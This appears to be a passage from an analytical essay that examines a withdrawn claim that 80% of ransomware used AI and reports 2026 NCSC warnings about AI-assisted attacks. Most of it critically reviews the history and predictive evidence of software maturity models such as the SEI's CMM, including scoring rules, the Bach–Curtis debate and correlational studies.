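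Critics also alleged a conflict of interest. Techzine reported that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* listed Michael Siegel, the paper's first author, as an adviser in February 2025, two months before publication. The paper's title page gives only his MIT positions. "Board" overstates the tie, because an advisory board doesn't run a company as a board of directors does, but readers had good reason to want to know about it.

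The paper's advice also suited Safe Security. Siegel and colleagues recommended AI-driven risk quantification and cited an article on Safe Security's website in support. None of this proves that the company's interest produced the 80% figure. Sterne's approach is enough here, because the flaws are visible in the paper's own tables and a reader can reject the figure without knowing whether the company's interest influenced it.

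MIT Sloan took the paper down later in 2025 and said it was updating it after recent reviews. Siegel told reporters that the main points were that ransomware groups were using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it" and that companies could prepare. If researchers still needed a way to measure the use of AI, they had no basis for a figure with two decimal places.

The school also changed its own article about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. It now gives general advice without the statistic, under an editor's note that the working paper "is being updated". The note was still there in May 2026, and no revised paper seems to have appeared. *How Does AI Transform Cyber Risk Management?* (Zeijlemaker, Lemiesa and colleagues, September 2025), a journal article, shares two MIT authors with the working paper and has none from Safe Security. It concludes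 that AI "both amplifies and mitigates systemic risk", but it came out before the withdrawal and isn't a corrected version.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

The failure of the 80% claim removed a reason to believe that AI was behind most ransomware, but it gave no reason to believe that AI-assisted attacks were rare or would stay rare. A figure that would have been the same whether such attacks were common or rare isn't evidence for or against the risk.

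Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, had made a more careful forecast. In an assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC said that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known weaknesses and so increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. People can check this forecast because it includes a mechanism and a date.

By autumn 2026 there were signs that the forecast was coming true. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that companies were finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. On 24 November, the NCSC's blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, with organisations in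 several sectors reporting incidents.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had begun using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out attacks and was originally built to test an organisation's defences. Paired with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, these frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. The weaknesses they exploit are not new, and they give the agents no ability that a typical attacker lacks. They are noisy, so defenders can detect them easily for now. The agency added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

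The NCSC has no software to sell, although a security agency may still benefit when people take threats seriously. Its warning is more credible because the agency also said that the attacks were familiar, easy to detect and mostly preventable. An agency that only wanted to cause alarm would have had little reason to say so.

The agency gave no count of attacks and no share of the total, and it described AI-assisted attacks of many kinds, not ransomware in particular. Its statement is good evidence that attackers were using AI more in late 2026, but it can't show what the true percentage was in 2024.

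## Where maturity levels came from

Anyone who sorts organisations into maturity levels assumes that the levels come in a natural order, that the practices at each level go together, and that organisations at higher levels do better. Researchers tested similar assumptions on an earlier model, before the best-known software model existed, and found little support for them.

### Nolan's stage hypothesis

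In 1973 the business researcher Richard Nolan proposed that companies pass through a fixed series of stages as they learn to manage computers. King and Kraemer (1984), in *Evolution and organizational information systems*, traced the idea back to three firms whose computing budgets Nolan had plotted over time. The budgets seemed to follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Nolan took the turning points of the curve as the borders between four stages:

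- **Initiation.** The company buys computers for a few basic jobs and plans very little.
- **Contagion.** Use spreads, costs climb and managers begin to worry.
- **Control.** Managers centralise computing and restrict spending, often too severely.
- **Integration.** Managers relax the controls enough for people to benefit from computing without runaway costs.

The model used the budget as a proxy for nearly everything else that was changing, from the technology to the company's strategy. King and Kraemer doubted that one number could represent all of these changes. They also pointed to local governments in California, whose computing budgets had grown roughly in a straight line.

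Nolan first called the idea a hypothesis. A year later he and a co-author were using it to advise managers, and in 1979 he described it as a "generic and empirically supported theory". El Emam and Goldenson (1999) describe in *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* how it became entrenched through textbooks.

By then the main prediction of Nolan's model, that computing costs would level off as companies reached the fourth stage, had failed. Costs kept rising fast. Nolan blamed new technology and added two stages, moving the predicted levelling-off to the sixth. King and Kraemer objected that he had rewritten the premises to suit a changed conclusion. Rising costs can't count as evidence against a model if its author can add a stage whenever costs fail to level off.

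Other researchers' tests also failed to support the model. It predicted that "mature" computing departments would have more formal data administration, but a 1981 study of 273 organisations didn't find this. King and Kraemer's own study of 56 cities in ten countries found that those with the most mature policies had the worst problems with computing. That is the opposite of what a manager would expect from the model, though it doesn't prove the policies did harm, since cities in trouble may have been quicker to adopt them.

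El Emam and Goldenson quote a review of the evidence which concluded that "most of the testable hypotheses have not been confirmed". The reviewers also found that the signs of maturity did not reliably rise together. This is a serious problem for any model with levels, because a company can be advanced in planning and backward in cost control, and a single stage can't describe both. Some researchers still valued Nolan's model as a way to organise their questions, which is a much smaller claim than the one in the textbooks.

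### From Crosby's grid to the Air Force

The word "maturity" came into software from manufacturing. In the 1979 book *Quality Is Free*, Philip Crosby, a former quality director at the conglomerate ITT, described a grid with five stages of quality management: uncertainty, awakening, enlightenment, wisdom and certainty. Managers rated their company on six subjects, such as how it handled problems and what poor quality cost as a share of sales. According to *Quality Management Maturity Grid*, a page on the programmers' website C2 Wiki, Crosby recommended that a company use the grid to compare its present position with its past and its goals, or to guide its direction. Neither use involves predicting what will happen to the company. The book became a best-seller and led Crosby to found a consulting firm and a training college.

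*Introduction to Software Process Improvement* (Humphrey, 1992) traces the maturity model of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) to IBM in the early 1980s, where a group combined the company's assessments of its laboratories' technical abilities with Crosby's stages. Watts Humphrey had worked at IBM before joining the SEI, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense. El Emam and Goldenson treat the SEI's model as independent of Nolan's, although the two share a form.

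The Air Force had to choose companies to write software for weapons and other systems, and the software kept arriving late. Humphrey mentions an unpublished review of 17 large military contracts in which the average schedule was 28 months and the average delay was 20 months. None finished on time. In 1986 the Air Force asked the SEI for a consistent way to identify the most capable contractors, and the SEI worked on one with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

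Humphrey published the five levels the following June in *Characterizing the Software Process* (1987). He had tried them on about 35 projects in ten organisations and judged that they "reasonably" represented the state of those organisations. Such a trial could show that the levels described real differences, but not whether a company's level predicted anything about its next project.

### What each level requires

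The SEI published the fullest early version, the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), in 1991 and revised it in 1993. *The Capability Maturity Model for Software*, by Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, divides the requirements into 18 "key process areas", each with its own goals.

| Level | Name | What the organisation must show | Required areas added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Nothing | 0 |
| 2 | Repeatable | Each project controls its requirements, plans, progress, subcontractors, quality checks and versions of the software | 6 |
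| 3 | Defined | The whole organisation has a standard process that projects adapt, a training programme and reviews of work by colleagues | 7 |
| 4 | Managed | Staff measure the process and the product, and use the numbers to control both | 2 |
| 5 | Optimizing | Staff trace the causes of defects, prevent them from recurring and bring in new methods systematically | 3 |

Each level is supposed to make the next one possible. Level 2 starts with realistic plans because a team with impossible deadlines will drop its reviews as soon as it falls behind. Once everyone follows a common process, measurements from different projects can be compared, which makes Level 4 worthwhile. At Level 5, the organisation uses those measurements to judge whether a change has helped.

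An organisation at Level 1 can still produce good software, but its results depend on who is on the project, and Paulk and colleagues expect them to be hard to repeat with other people. Humphrey's test was to watch what happens in a crisis. If people abandon their procedures and just write and test code, the organisation is probably at Level 1, regardless of what is in its manuals.

### How the scoring worked

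Before the CMM, assessors determined maturity levels with a questionnaire. *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987) contains yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a formal procedure for estimating the size of a program. Assessors visited for about three days and asked for evidence behind the answers. To reach Level 2, a project needed a yes on at least 80% of the Level 2 questions and at least 90% of those marked with an asterisk. According to a footnote, Humphrey and colleagues set these thresholds "arbitrarily" to promote consistency.

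For Level 3, assessors pooled the questions for Levels 2 and 3 and applied the same percentages, so a high score on the Level 2 questions could make up for a low score on the Level 3 questions. Suppose each level had 40 questions. A project that answered yes to all 40 at Level 2 and 24 at Level 3 would have 64 out of 80, or 80%. If it also met the threshold for the asterisked questions, it would reach Level 3 after answering yes to only 60% of the Level 3 questions.

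The organisation's level was the average of its projects' levels. If one company had four projects at Level 2, and another had two at Level 1 and two at Level 3, both would be rated Level 2, but only the first company's customers would know what level of project to expect.

The CMM replaced the percentages with a stricter rule. To reach a level, an organisation must satisfy every key process area at that level and below, which means achieving all of each area's goals. Strengths could no longer offset weaknesses, but the rule created a new way for unlike organisations to get the same grade. A company that satisfies 12 of the 13 areas for Levels 2 and 3 but doesn't manage its requirements formally is at Level 1, along with a company that satisfies none of them.

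The SEI's assessors also drew up a profile of which areas an organisation had satisfied. That profile would show the difference between these two companies, which the maturity level does not show.

The questionnaire became a starting point for interviews and document checks. In *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) regretted that people had too often mistaken the questionnaire for the model itself. They also warned that two assessments of the same company could differ because the assessors had looked at different divisions or projects. A large company described as "Level 3" may therefore have only one site at that level.

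### New owners and paid appraisals

The SEI was close to finishing a second version of the CMM when it stopped work in 1997, according to Paulk's history of the model. It turned instead to Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which merged the software model with related ones for systems engineering and product development. CMMI came out in 2000 and kept the five levels but renamed two of them. Carnegie Mellon later moved it into a separate CMMI Institute, and ISACA, a professional association best known for certifying IT auditors, bought the institute in 2016.

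Companies were selling assessments long before that. By the early 1990s the SEI had trained and licensed commercial vendors to run them. A typical team had six to eight people from the organisation under assessment and one or two trained coaches. The visit lasted a week, but the whole exercise took at least four to six months, including preparation and follow-up. The vendor might then help with the improvement plan, and Humphrey advised a reassessment after about 18 months, so one assessment could easily lead to further sales.

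Today, an organisation that wants a CMMI rating hires a company licensed by ISACA, and a certified lead appraiser runs the appraisal. A full rating lasts three years, after which the organisation has to pay for another appraisal to keep it. Because the organisation being rated is the appraiser's client, there is some commercial pressure to rate generously. ISACA's checks on appraisers work against that pressure, since the rating would lose its value if any organisation could buy one.

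CMMI appraisers do at least examine documents and interview staff. McKinsey's AI maturity scores, by contrast, rest on survey answers alone.

### Bach against Curtis

The sharpest public argument about the CMM took place in 1994. In *The Immaturity of CMM*, James Bach (1994) attacked the model from the point of view of companies that sold packaged software for personal computers. He had worked on software processes at one of them, Borland. Bill Curtis answered the charges one by one in *A Mature View of the CMM*. He had helped write the CMM and by then also worked for TeraQuest Metrics, a software process consultancy, so he had both a reputation and a business at stake.

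#### Theory and evidence

Bach argued that the CMM had no formal theory behind it, only the experience of "very knowledgeable people". He reasoned that other knowledgeable people with different experience could write a different model with an equal claim to be right. Curtis replied that the CMM applied principles that had worked in manufacturing, above all that nobody can improve a process they can't repeat, just as a golf instructor can't correct a beginner who swings differently every time. He considered whether this amounted to a theory an entertaining academic debate.

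The principle is sensible and gives a reason to put stable planning before measurement, but it doesn't show that there are five levels or that defect prevention belongs in the last of them. Bach pointed out that Borland reviewed its finished projects to learn from mistakes, which looked like defect prevention at a company he placed at Level 1.

Bach thought the CMM success stories might only show what people can do when they work together on anything. To find out, researchers would have to compare the CMM with other approaches under controlled conditions. Curtis cited a growing number of case studies and said few companies would volunteer for the control group, because shareholders wouldn't like "placebo improvements".

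That is a fair reason for the lack of a randomised trial. But Bach had asked for a comparison with other methods, which wouldn't require a placebo. Curtis also acknowledged that many organisations had made no lasting gains after an assessment, and blamed this mostly on poor execution or a lack of executive support. He may have been right. But if we credit the model for successes and blame managers for failures, the case studies would look favourable whether or not the model worked.

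The published returns have the same weakness. Paulk and colleagues reported that companies typically got back five to eight times what they had spent, but only for "successful" improvement efforts. A company deciding whether to start needs the average for all efforts, including the unsuccessful ones.

#### Process and people

Bach charged that the CMM "reveres process, but ignores people". He thought it assumed that a defined process could make up for mediocre staff. He argued that software was at least as hard as chess, and that nobody had written down steps that would make a person play chess well. Curtis called this a misrepresentation and quoted Humphrey: "Attracting the best people is vital". The CMM was meant to help talented people coordinate, and the SEI was developing a companion model for hiring, training and keeping them.

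Curtis was right about Humphrey's attitude, but a version of Bach's point still holds. Paulk and colleagues say the CMM doesn't cover how to select, motivate or keep competent people, although they call this crucial to a project's success. A company could lose its ten best engineers and keep the same rating. Anyone who uses the rating to predict results leaves out staff competence, which both sides thought essential.

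#### Successful companies at Level 1

Bach's favourite evidence was that software companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Borland rarely managed their requirements as formally as Level 2 requires. He argued that they would probably all be at Level 1, alongside any failed start-up. Curtis answered that most personal-computer software companies had already disappeared, and that the survivors were notorious for late and faulty products.

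Bach's examples show that a company can make a lot of money at Level 1, but the SEI had made a different claim, that mature organisations keep to their schedules and budgets and make fewer errors. Curtis's failed companies don't establish that claim, because he didn't compare them with similar companies at higher levels.

Bach also said that IBM scored high for maturity but had made a mess of a huge air traffic control project for the Federal Aviation Administration. Curtis replied that, according to IBM's own officials, the trouble came from bypassing many of the company's standard processes to meet an unrealistic schedule. If so, the failure discredits the rating as a forecast, though not the processes themselves, because the customer hired a highly rated organisation and got a project that wasn't run the way the rating described.

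#### Chasing the grade

Bach and Curtis nearly agreed on the danger of pursuing levels for their own sake. Bach described "level envy", in which a company pursues a higher grade and forgets about better software. Curtis had heard executives at respected companies repeat "Level 5 by 1995!" and thought it a poor basis for a programme. When everyone has an interest in the next level, he wrote, the assessment turns into an audit and "the answers are canned". A rating collected under those conditions is weaker evidence, because rehearsed answers reveal less about how a company actually works.

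In a 1999 postscript, Bach accepted the CMM as a useful list of issues to consider but still rejected it as a philosophy of good engineering. The two sides were then closer on how a company might use the model than on what its grade meant.

#### The ends of the scale

In 1997 the software engineers Mohamed Fayad and Mauri Laitinen criticised the levels themselves. Most organisations were at Level 1, which grouped experienced developers who used few formal processes with people who had no idea what they were doing. Level 5 was so rare that holding an ordinary company to it was like assessing joggers against Olympic runners. The scale was therefore least informative about most of the industry.

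The SEI's own figures support them. In Humphrey's summary of assessments up to January 1992, most sites were at Level 1 and none were at Levels 4 or 5. Paulk and colleagues admitted a year later that they knew less about the top two levels because so few organisations had reached them. They had based their descriptions of those levels largely on principle and on other industries.

### Three uses for one rating

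People have used maturity ratings to guide improvement, choose suppliers and predict failure. A rating can be good for one use and poor for another, because each use depends on different evidence.

To trust the model as a guide to improvement, a company needs evidence that organisations do better with its practices than they would have without them. The rating itself hardly matters for this purpose. For example, a checklist may prevent accidents at every airline that uses it, but if all airlines use it, that information can't help anyone predict which one will crash next.

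A buyer choosing between suppliers needs to know that higher-rated bidders tend to do better on the kind of work being bought, and that different assessors would rank the bidders in the same order. The buyer doesn't need to know why one supplier does better than another.

A forecaster needs rates, such as the share of projects that fail at each level, from organisations like the one in the forecast. Suppose 50% of projects at Level 1 contractors run late, compared with 40% at Level 3 contractors. A buyer with two otherwise equal bids should prefer the Level 3 contractor. A forecaster can put the chance of a late Level 3 project at 40%, but only if someone has counted the late projects, because the levels themselves only rank contractors. A Level 1 contractor still can't tell from these rates whether moving up would help, since well-run companies may find it easier both to earn a high rating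 and to deliver on time.

The SEI built its model for the first two purposes, and it was more careful about the second than its customers were. Bollinger and McGowan (1991), in *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, argued that the grading of contractors was unfair and too narrow. Humphrey and Curtis (1991), in *Comments on 'a critical look'*, replied that the SEI told evaluators not to base their contract recommendations on the grades. Evaluators were supposed to profile each bidder's strengths and weaknesses and weigh the risks for that particular contract.

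But the SEI also encouraged people to read the level as a forecast. Its 1987 method gave buyers a procedure for working out a single level and was based on the principle that past experience is a good predictor of future performance. In 1993 Paulk and colleagues wrote that an organisation's maturity "helps to predict a project's ability to meet its goals". They illustrated this with five curves, one for each level, in which projects finished faster, cost less and came closer to target as maturity rose. The curves showed what the SEI expected, not project data, and the paper's supporting evidence came from other industries and a few early case studies.

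Elsewhere the same authors cautioned that the CMM did not guarantee successful products and that its practices reflected large government contractors, so other organisations would have to adapt them. Humphrey, too, had distinguished an organisation's capability from its performance, which also depends on things like changes in what the customer wants. Such warnings are easy to lose because "Level 3" fits into a tender document more easily than a profile of 18 areas, which takes a page to explain.

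In *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (2009) looked back at the early evaluations, which used 85 yes-or-no questions to produce a label that could bar a company from bidding for federal work. They called this an "astonishingly sparse" set of data for the purpose. But they had come to see CMMI as a reasonable collection of practices, necessary for important software but not sufficient.

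By 1994 there was a proposal to require a CMM rating from bidders on all Air Force software contracts. Under such a rule, a low level counts as a sign that a project will go badly. Because of the proposal, two Air Force captains, Flowe and Thordahl, used their master's thesis, *A Correlational Study of the SEI's Capability Maturity Model* (1994), to check whether projects at more mature contractors had gone better.

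## Whether software maturity levels predicted results

Flowe and Thordahl asked about predictive validity, the degree to which a rating predicts the outcome that people use it to predict. Maturity levels have predictive validity to the extent that organisations with higher levels deliver better software, or deliver it closer to schedule and budget. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent assessments give the same rating, for example whether a different team would also have placed a company at Level 3.

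A rating can be reliable and still predict nothing. El Emam and Goldenson give the example of measuring children's intelligence by how far they can throw a stone. The distances would be much the same from one day to the next, but they wouldn't measure intelligence. But a rating has to be reliable to predict much. If a company's level depended mainly on who assessed it, the level would be mostly noise.

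### Do independent ratings agree?

Many of the early reliability studies measured internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to different questions in an assessment rise and fall together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

alpha = N / (N − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

N is the number of questions. If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is zero. If the answers move together perfectly, alpha is 1. In El Emam and Goldenson's example, the variances of five questions add up to 15.81 and the total score has a variance of 53.95, so alpha is 1.25 × (1 − 0.293), or 0.88. Researchers often accept 0.7 in early work but want at least 0.9 when important decisions depend on the score.

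The SEI's 1987 questionnaire had 85 questions and an alpha between 0.92 and 0.94. Its alpha was high partly because alpha rises with the number of questions. With 26 questions of the same quality, it would have been 0.78 to 0.84.

*The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002), a much larger study from the SEI itself, analysed 676 full assessments from January 2000 to April 2002. The model's key process areas fell into three groups, one for Level 2, one for Level 3, and one for Levels 4 and 5 together. Alpha was above 0.9 in each group. The grouping supports the model's lower boundaries but not the one between Levels 4 and 5.

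Even with a high alpha, a buyer wouldn't know whether a second team would reach the same verdict. One team rates every area in an assessment, so a generous team will pass most areas and a strict team will fail most, and both sets of ratings will look consistent. A company preparing for Level 3 also works on all the Level 3 areas at once, which makes them likely to pass together and raises alpha.

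Researchers tested that more directly in trials of ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard for assessing software processes that was then still a draft. (It gives each process its own capability level, whereas the CMM gives the whole organisation one.) They split assessment teams into groups, had each group rate the same processes separately, and measured agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

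kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance can be large. Two assessors who each pass 80% of processes at random will both pass 64% and both fail 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is only about 0.38.

In the trials, a quarter of the kappas were 0.44 or lower, half were 0.62 or lower, and a quarter were above 0.78. On a scale that medical researchers use for doctors' diagnoses, anything below 0.40 is poor and anything above 0.75 is excellent, so most of the kappas were better than poor.

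But the groups had attended the same interviews and read the same documents. El Emam and Goldenson point out that such trials measure agreement between raters, which is easier to get than agreement between whole assessments, where each team chooses its own projects and interviews. None of the studies in their review repeated a whole assessment. Doing so would have been expensive, and the company might have changed in the meantime.

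In some of the trials, assessors from inside the company rated it systematically differently from outsiders. When researchers asked 26 assessors what affects reliability, only three said that being internal or external had a high influence, while 24 said the lead assessor's competence did.

### The Air Force contracts

Flowe and Thordahl could measure outcomes without relying on anyone's opinion of how a project had gone, because Air Force contractors had to report costs and schedules in a standard format. The cost index divides the budgeted value of the completed work by what the contractor spent on it. An index of 1 means the project is on budget, and 0.5 means each dollar has bought 50 cents' worth of planned work. The schedule index compares the work completed by a given date with the work planned for completion by then.

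Flowe and Thordahl found that projects at more mature contractors generally came closer to their targets. El Emam and Goldenson thought the statistical test didn't fit the claim. The test checked for any difference between maturity levels, but the maturity model predicts a particular order. The test also used the raw performance indices, where 1 means a project hit its target, but the model predicts that mature organisations will hit their targets rather than beat them. El Emam and Goldenson therefore measured how far each index was from 1, in either direction, and used a test designed for ordered groups.

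They kept 25 observations. The medians below come from the data they printed.

| CMM level | Observations | Median distance from cost target | Median distance from schedule target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 76% | 45% |
| 2 | 11 | 22% | 5% |
| 3 | 11 | 5% | 5% |

Maturity level was strongly related to how close projects came to their budgets. If the two were unrelated, a pattern this clear would turn up about once in 10,000 tries. The pattern also holds without the three Level 1 observations. Pairing every Level 2 observation with every Level 3 observation gives 121 pairs, and the Level 2 project was further from its budget in 112 of them.

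The schedule result is much weaker. El Emam and Goldenson counted it as significant because they accepted a one in ten chance of a false positive, and it barely met that threshold. Levels 2 and 3 are indistinguishable, so the whole pattern comes from three Level 1 observations, one of which was within 6% of its schedule.

A contractor can finish closer to budget without being cheaper. Six of the 11 Level 2 observations were under budget, some by a wide margin, and the median cost index was 1.11 at Level 2 and 0.99 at Level 3. El Emam and Goldenson found no significant trend when they tested whether the raw cost index rose with maturity. The more mature contractors were more predictable, as the SEI had promised, but a customer might have been happy with some of the Level 2 projects that came in unexpectedly under budget.

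There are several reasons not to treat this as a forecast. A project with two assessments counted twice, and several projects could belong to one contract, so the data contain fewer than 25 independent cases. The cost figures cover the 12 months around each assessment, so some of the performance came before the rating meant to predict it. El Emam and Goldenson also left out the evaluations that the government used to choose contractors, because they were interested in process improvement, but the Air Force proposal was about choosing contractors.

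### Motorola's 34 projects

The most striking figures come from a single company, Motorola. Diaz and Sligo (1997), in *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola*, compared 34 projects in its Government Electronics Division. They counted defects per million "assembly-equivalent" lines of code, a unit that puts different programming languages on one scale.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
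|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 3 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Defects per million lines | Not available | 890 | 411 | 205 | 126 |
| Speed compared with an older project | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Productivity (Level 2 = 1) | Not available | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The defect rate at Level 5 was a seventh of the rate at Level 2. Speed and productivity were worse at Level 3 than at Level 2, which Diaz and Sligo attributed to the number of new procedures staff had to absorb at once. They concluded that Level 3 was the least beneficial level for an organisation to aim for. Both worked at Motorola, and they deserve credit for publishing a result so awkward for a programme the company had championed.

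The defect figures also have problems. Each project team assessed its own project every quarter. A "defect" was a problem that escaped the phase of work in which someone had introduced it, so a design mistake that reviewers caught during design didn't count. Better reviews would lower the defect rate even if engineers made as many mistakes. Catching mistakes early is a benefit because early fixes are cheaper, but the defect rate doesn't measure what customers found.

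Most of the projects were also unfinished. Diaz and Sligo adjusted for the share of work completed, but design mistakes often surface only in testing, so a young project can appear to have fewer defects than it does. The division was trying to start all its new projects at Level 5, so the Level 5 projects were probably the youngest.

Motorola was running two other programmes at the same time, one to reduce defects and one to cut development times tenfold. Diaz and Sligo say that the gains weren't entirely due to the CMM. Even so, they credited process improvement with the whole difference in defects when they calculated a return on investment of 677%. They compared savings of $611,200 on a typical project with a cost of $90,180, which covers the project's share of running the improvement programme but not the years the division had spent moving up from Level 2.

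Other researchers cited the figures without their qualifications. Agrawal and Chari wrote in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* that defects fell from 890 to 126 as a Motorola unit improved from Level 2 to Level 5, but Diaz and Sligo had compared different projects at different levels rather than following one unit as it improved.

### One company over many years

Following one organisation over time avoids some of these problems. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 software products from a large IT firm. Products from periods when the firm's processes were more mature had higher quality, measured by how few defects testers found for a given amount of code.

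Agrawal and Chari found that 1% more maturity went with 1.589% more quality. If the level numbers are treated as quantities, moving from Level 2 to Level 3 is a 50% increase in maturity, and defects per line would fall by nearly half. At Motorola, the drop between the same levels was 54%. The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation assumes that Level 4 is twice as mature as Level 2, and the levels are only ranks.

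Higher maturity by itself was associated with more development effort, presumably because planning and reviews take time. But higher quality reduced rework by more than the new procedures added to the work, so total effort and development time both fell. In an earlier analysis of 30 products, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan (1998) estimated that 1% higher quality was associated with 0.45% less development time and 0.61% less effort. At those rates, doubling quality would cut development time by about 27% and effort by about 34%, before counting the time and effort the procedures add. They also found that each round of improvement raised quality by less than the one before.

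A lower defect count doesn't help much if the remaining defects are the dangerous ones. Hewlett-Packard cut its defect density by a factor of six over nine years, but its critical and serious defects fell only by a factor of 2.5. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter studied this problem in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, using 7,545 defects from 20 years of work on an inventory system. Outside assessors rated the developer's maturity, and the developer and the customer both reviewed the severity of each defect.

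On average, 58% of the defects found during development were severe. A one-level increase in maturity was associated with a drop of about 2.7 percentage points in the chance that such a defect was severe. The estimated effect was about five times as strong for defects that users found after delivery, a drop of roughly 14 points from an average of 61%. The benefit was larger for big or complex systems and smaller when the customer's requirements were unclear.

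These results concern the share of defects that were severe, so they don't prove on their own that the number of severe defects fell. Together with the earlier evidence that total defects fell, they make a drop in that number likely.

Maturity fell from Level 3 back to Level 2 in the thirteenth year of the record, then recovered and eventually reached Level 5. This drop gave the researchers some chance of separating the effect of maturity from the effect of time. But the drop was brief, and engineers who work on one system for 20 years get to know it whatever procedures they follow.

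The sample of 7,545 defects is also smaller than it sounds. The system had 7.7 million lines of code and the average project had 175,000, which suggests about 44 projects. All the defects in a project share its maturity score, so they carry much less information about maturity than the same number of separate projects would. The organisation also resembles the one in the earlier studies by Harter and colleagues. If it is the same one, the studies are not independent confirmations.

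### Large firms and small ones

El Emam and Birk (1999) studied the ISO/IEC 15504 trials, which covered many organisations, in *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability* and *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability*. Across the two papers, they compared the ratings of four processes with six measures of project performance: budget, schedule, customer satisfaction, meeting the requirements, productivity and staff morale. They analysed organisations with up to 50 IT staff separately from larger ones, which made 48 comparisons in all.

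The table lists the links they counted as statistically significant. The numbers are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The signs are arranged so that a positive number means better performance.

| Process | Projects | Small organisations | Large organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | 56 | None | Productivity (0.63) |
| Design | 45 | Schedule (0.45) | Budget (0.48), schedule (0.68), customer satisfaction (0.47), meeting requirements (0.52), morale (0.55) |
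| Coding | 32 | None | Budget (0.88) |
| Integration and testing | 36 | None | Productivity (0.50) |

In large organisations, eight of the 24 comparisons were significant, five of them for design. In small organisations, only one was, and it is doubtful because the estimate was only 1.6 times its standard error and would not remain significant after a full correction for testing six measures at once. The link between testing and productivity in large organisations probably wouldn't remain significant either. The very high figure for coding and budgets comes from only 14 projects.

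With about 20 projects in each group, El Emam and Birk could have missed a moderate effect, so the many blanks don't prove that better processes do nothing for small firms. But some better processes went with worse results. Small firms with better requirements analysis, for example, tended to do slightly worse at meeting requirements, although the difference could easily be chance.

The assessment's sponsor usually rated performance in a questionnaire after the assessment. A sponsor who has just seen a project score well may remember its performance more favorably, which would inflate the correlations. But if this were the main explanation, the correlations should have appeared almost everywhere, and they didn't.

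Other research on company size is contradictory. Two studies found that size made no difference to the benefits of mature processes, but an older one found that standard procedures were associated with success in small organisations but not in large ones.

### Savings in effort

In a 1997 doctoral thesis, Brad Clark found that projects satisfying more of the CMM's requirements took less effort, after allowing for their size, the experience of their staff and other factors. In a later article, Clark estimated from 161 projects that effort fell by between 4% and 11% with each maturity level.

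Moving up three levels at that rate would reduce effort by 12% to 30%. At Motorola, Level 5 projects were 2.8 times as productive as Level 2 projects, so they took 64% less effort to produce the same amount of code. This larger reduction suggests that much of Motorola's gain came from other changes, such as reusing old code and generating new code automatically.

Not all the practices save effort, either. El Emam and Birk describe a study of 34 projects at two Indian software firms, in which technical practices such as managing requirements were associated with less effort but longer schedules. Quality practices such as peer review were associated with less rework but more effort overall.

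Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at four companies that were all at Level 5. Software size was the only factor that significantly affected effort, defects or development time. Staff skill, schedule pressure and changes to the requirements made no significant difference, and Agrawal and Chari concluded that mature processes had reduced their influence.

That conclusion needs a comparison with less mature companies, which the study didn't include. A sample of 37 projects can also miss real effects, especially when some projects lack data on some factors. The four companies may have hired people of similar ability, in which case skill couldn't explain much of the difference between their projects.

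Agrawal and Chari also report that their model predicted effort to within about 12%, while older models had been off by several hundred per cent. The 12% is hard to reconcile with their other results. Project size left about a third of the variation in effort unexplained, and the projects varied so much in size that typical errors should be around a factor of two. The 12% may be the error in the logarithm of effort, which is what the model predicts. For a typical project, that would mean an error of a factor of about 2.4 in the effort itself, so the model would be much less accurate than the 12% figure suggests.

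### From correlation to cause

El Emam and Goldenson state that none of the studies they reviewed shows that higher maturity caused better performance. Yet they conclude in their abstract that the evidence supports using assessments as "an effective tool for process improvement", which is a causal claim.

Good management could explain both the ratings and the results. Companies that volunteer for an assessment, keep careful records and let researchers see them are probably better managed than most.

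Published reports of failure are also scarce. Suppose 100 companies start an improvement programme that does nothing, and defects happen to fall at half of them. Those 50 can publish a truthful success story, and the other 50 have little reason to publish anything. El Emam and Goldenson note that all the case studies they cite are successes. El Emam and Birk warned that people with a "large vested interest" in process assessment might suppress disappointing results. That risk makes their own published null results more valuable.

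Missing data is another problem, because immature companies rarely measure their defects or effort. In one survey of 300 measurement programmes started since 1980, fewer than 75 were considered successful by 1990. Leaving out companies without data can also bias the findings against the model, because removing the weakest performers narrows the range of companies compared and makes a real relationship harder to see.

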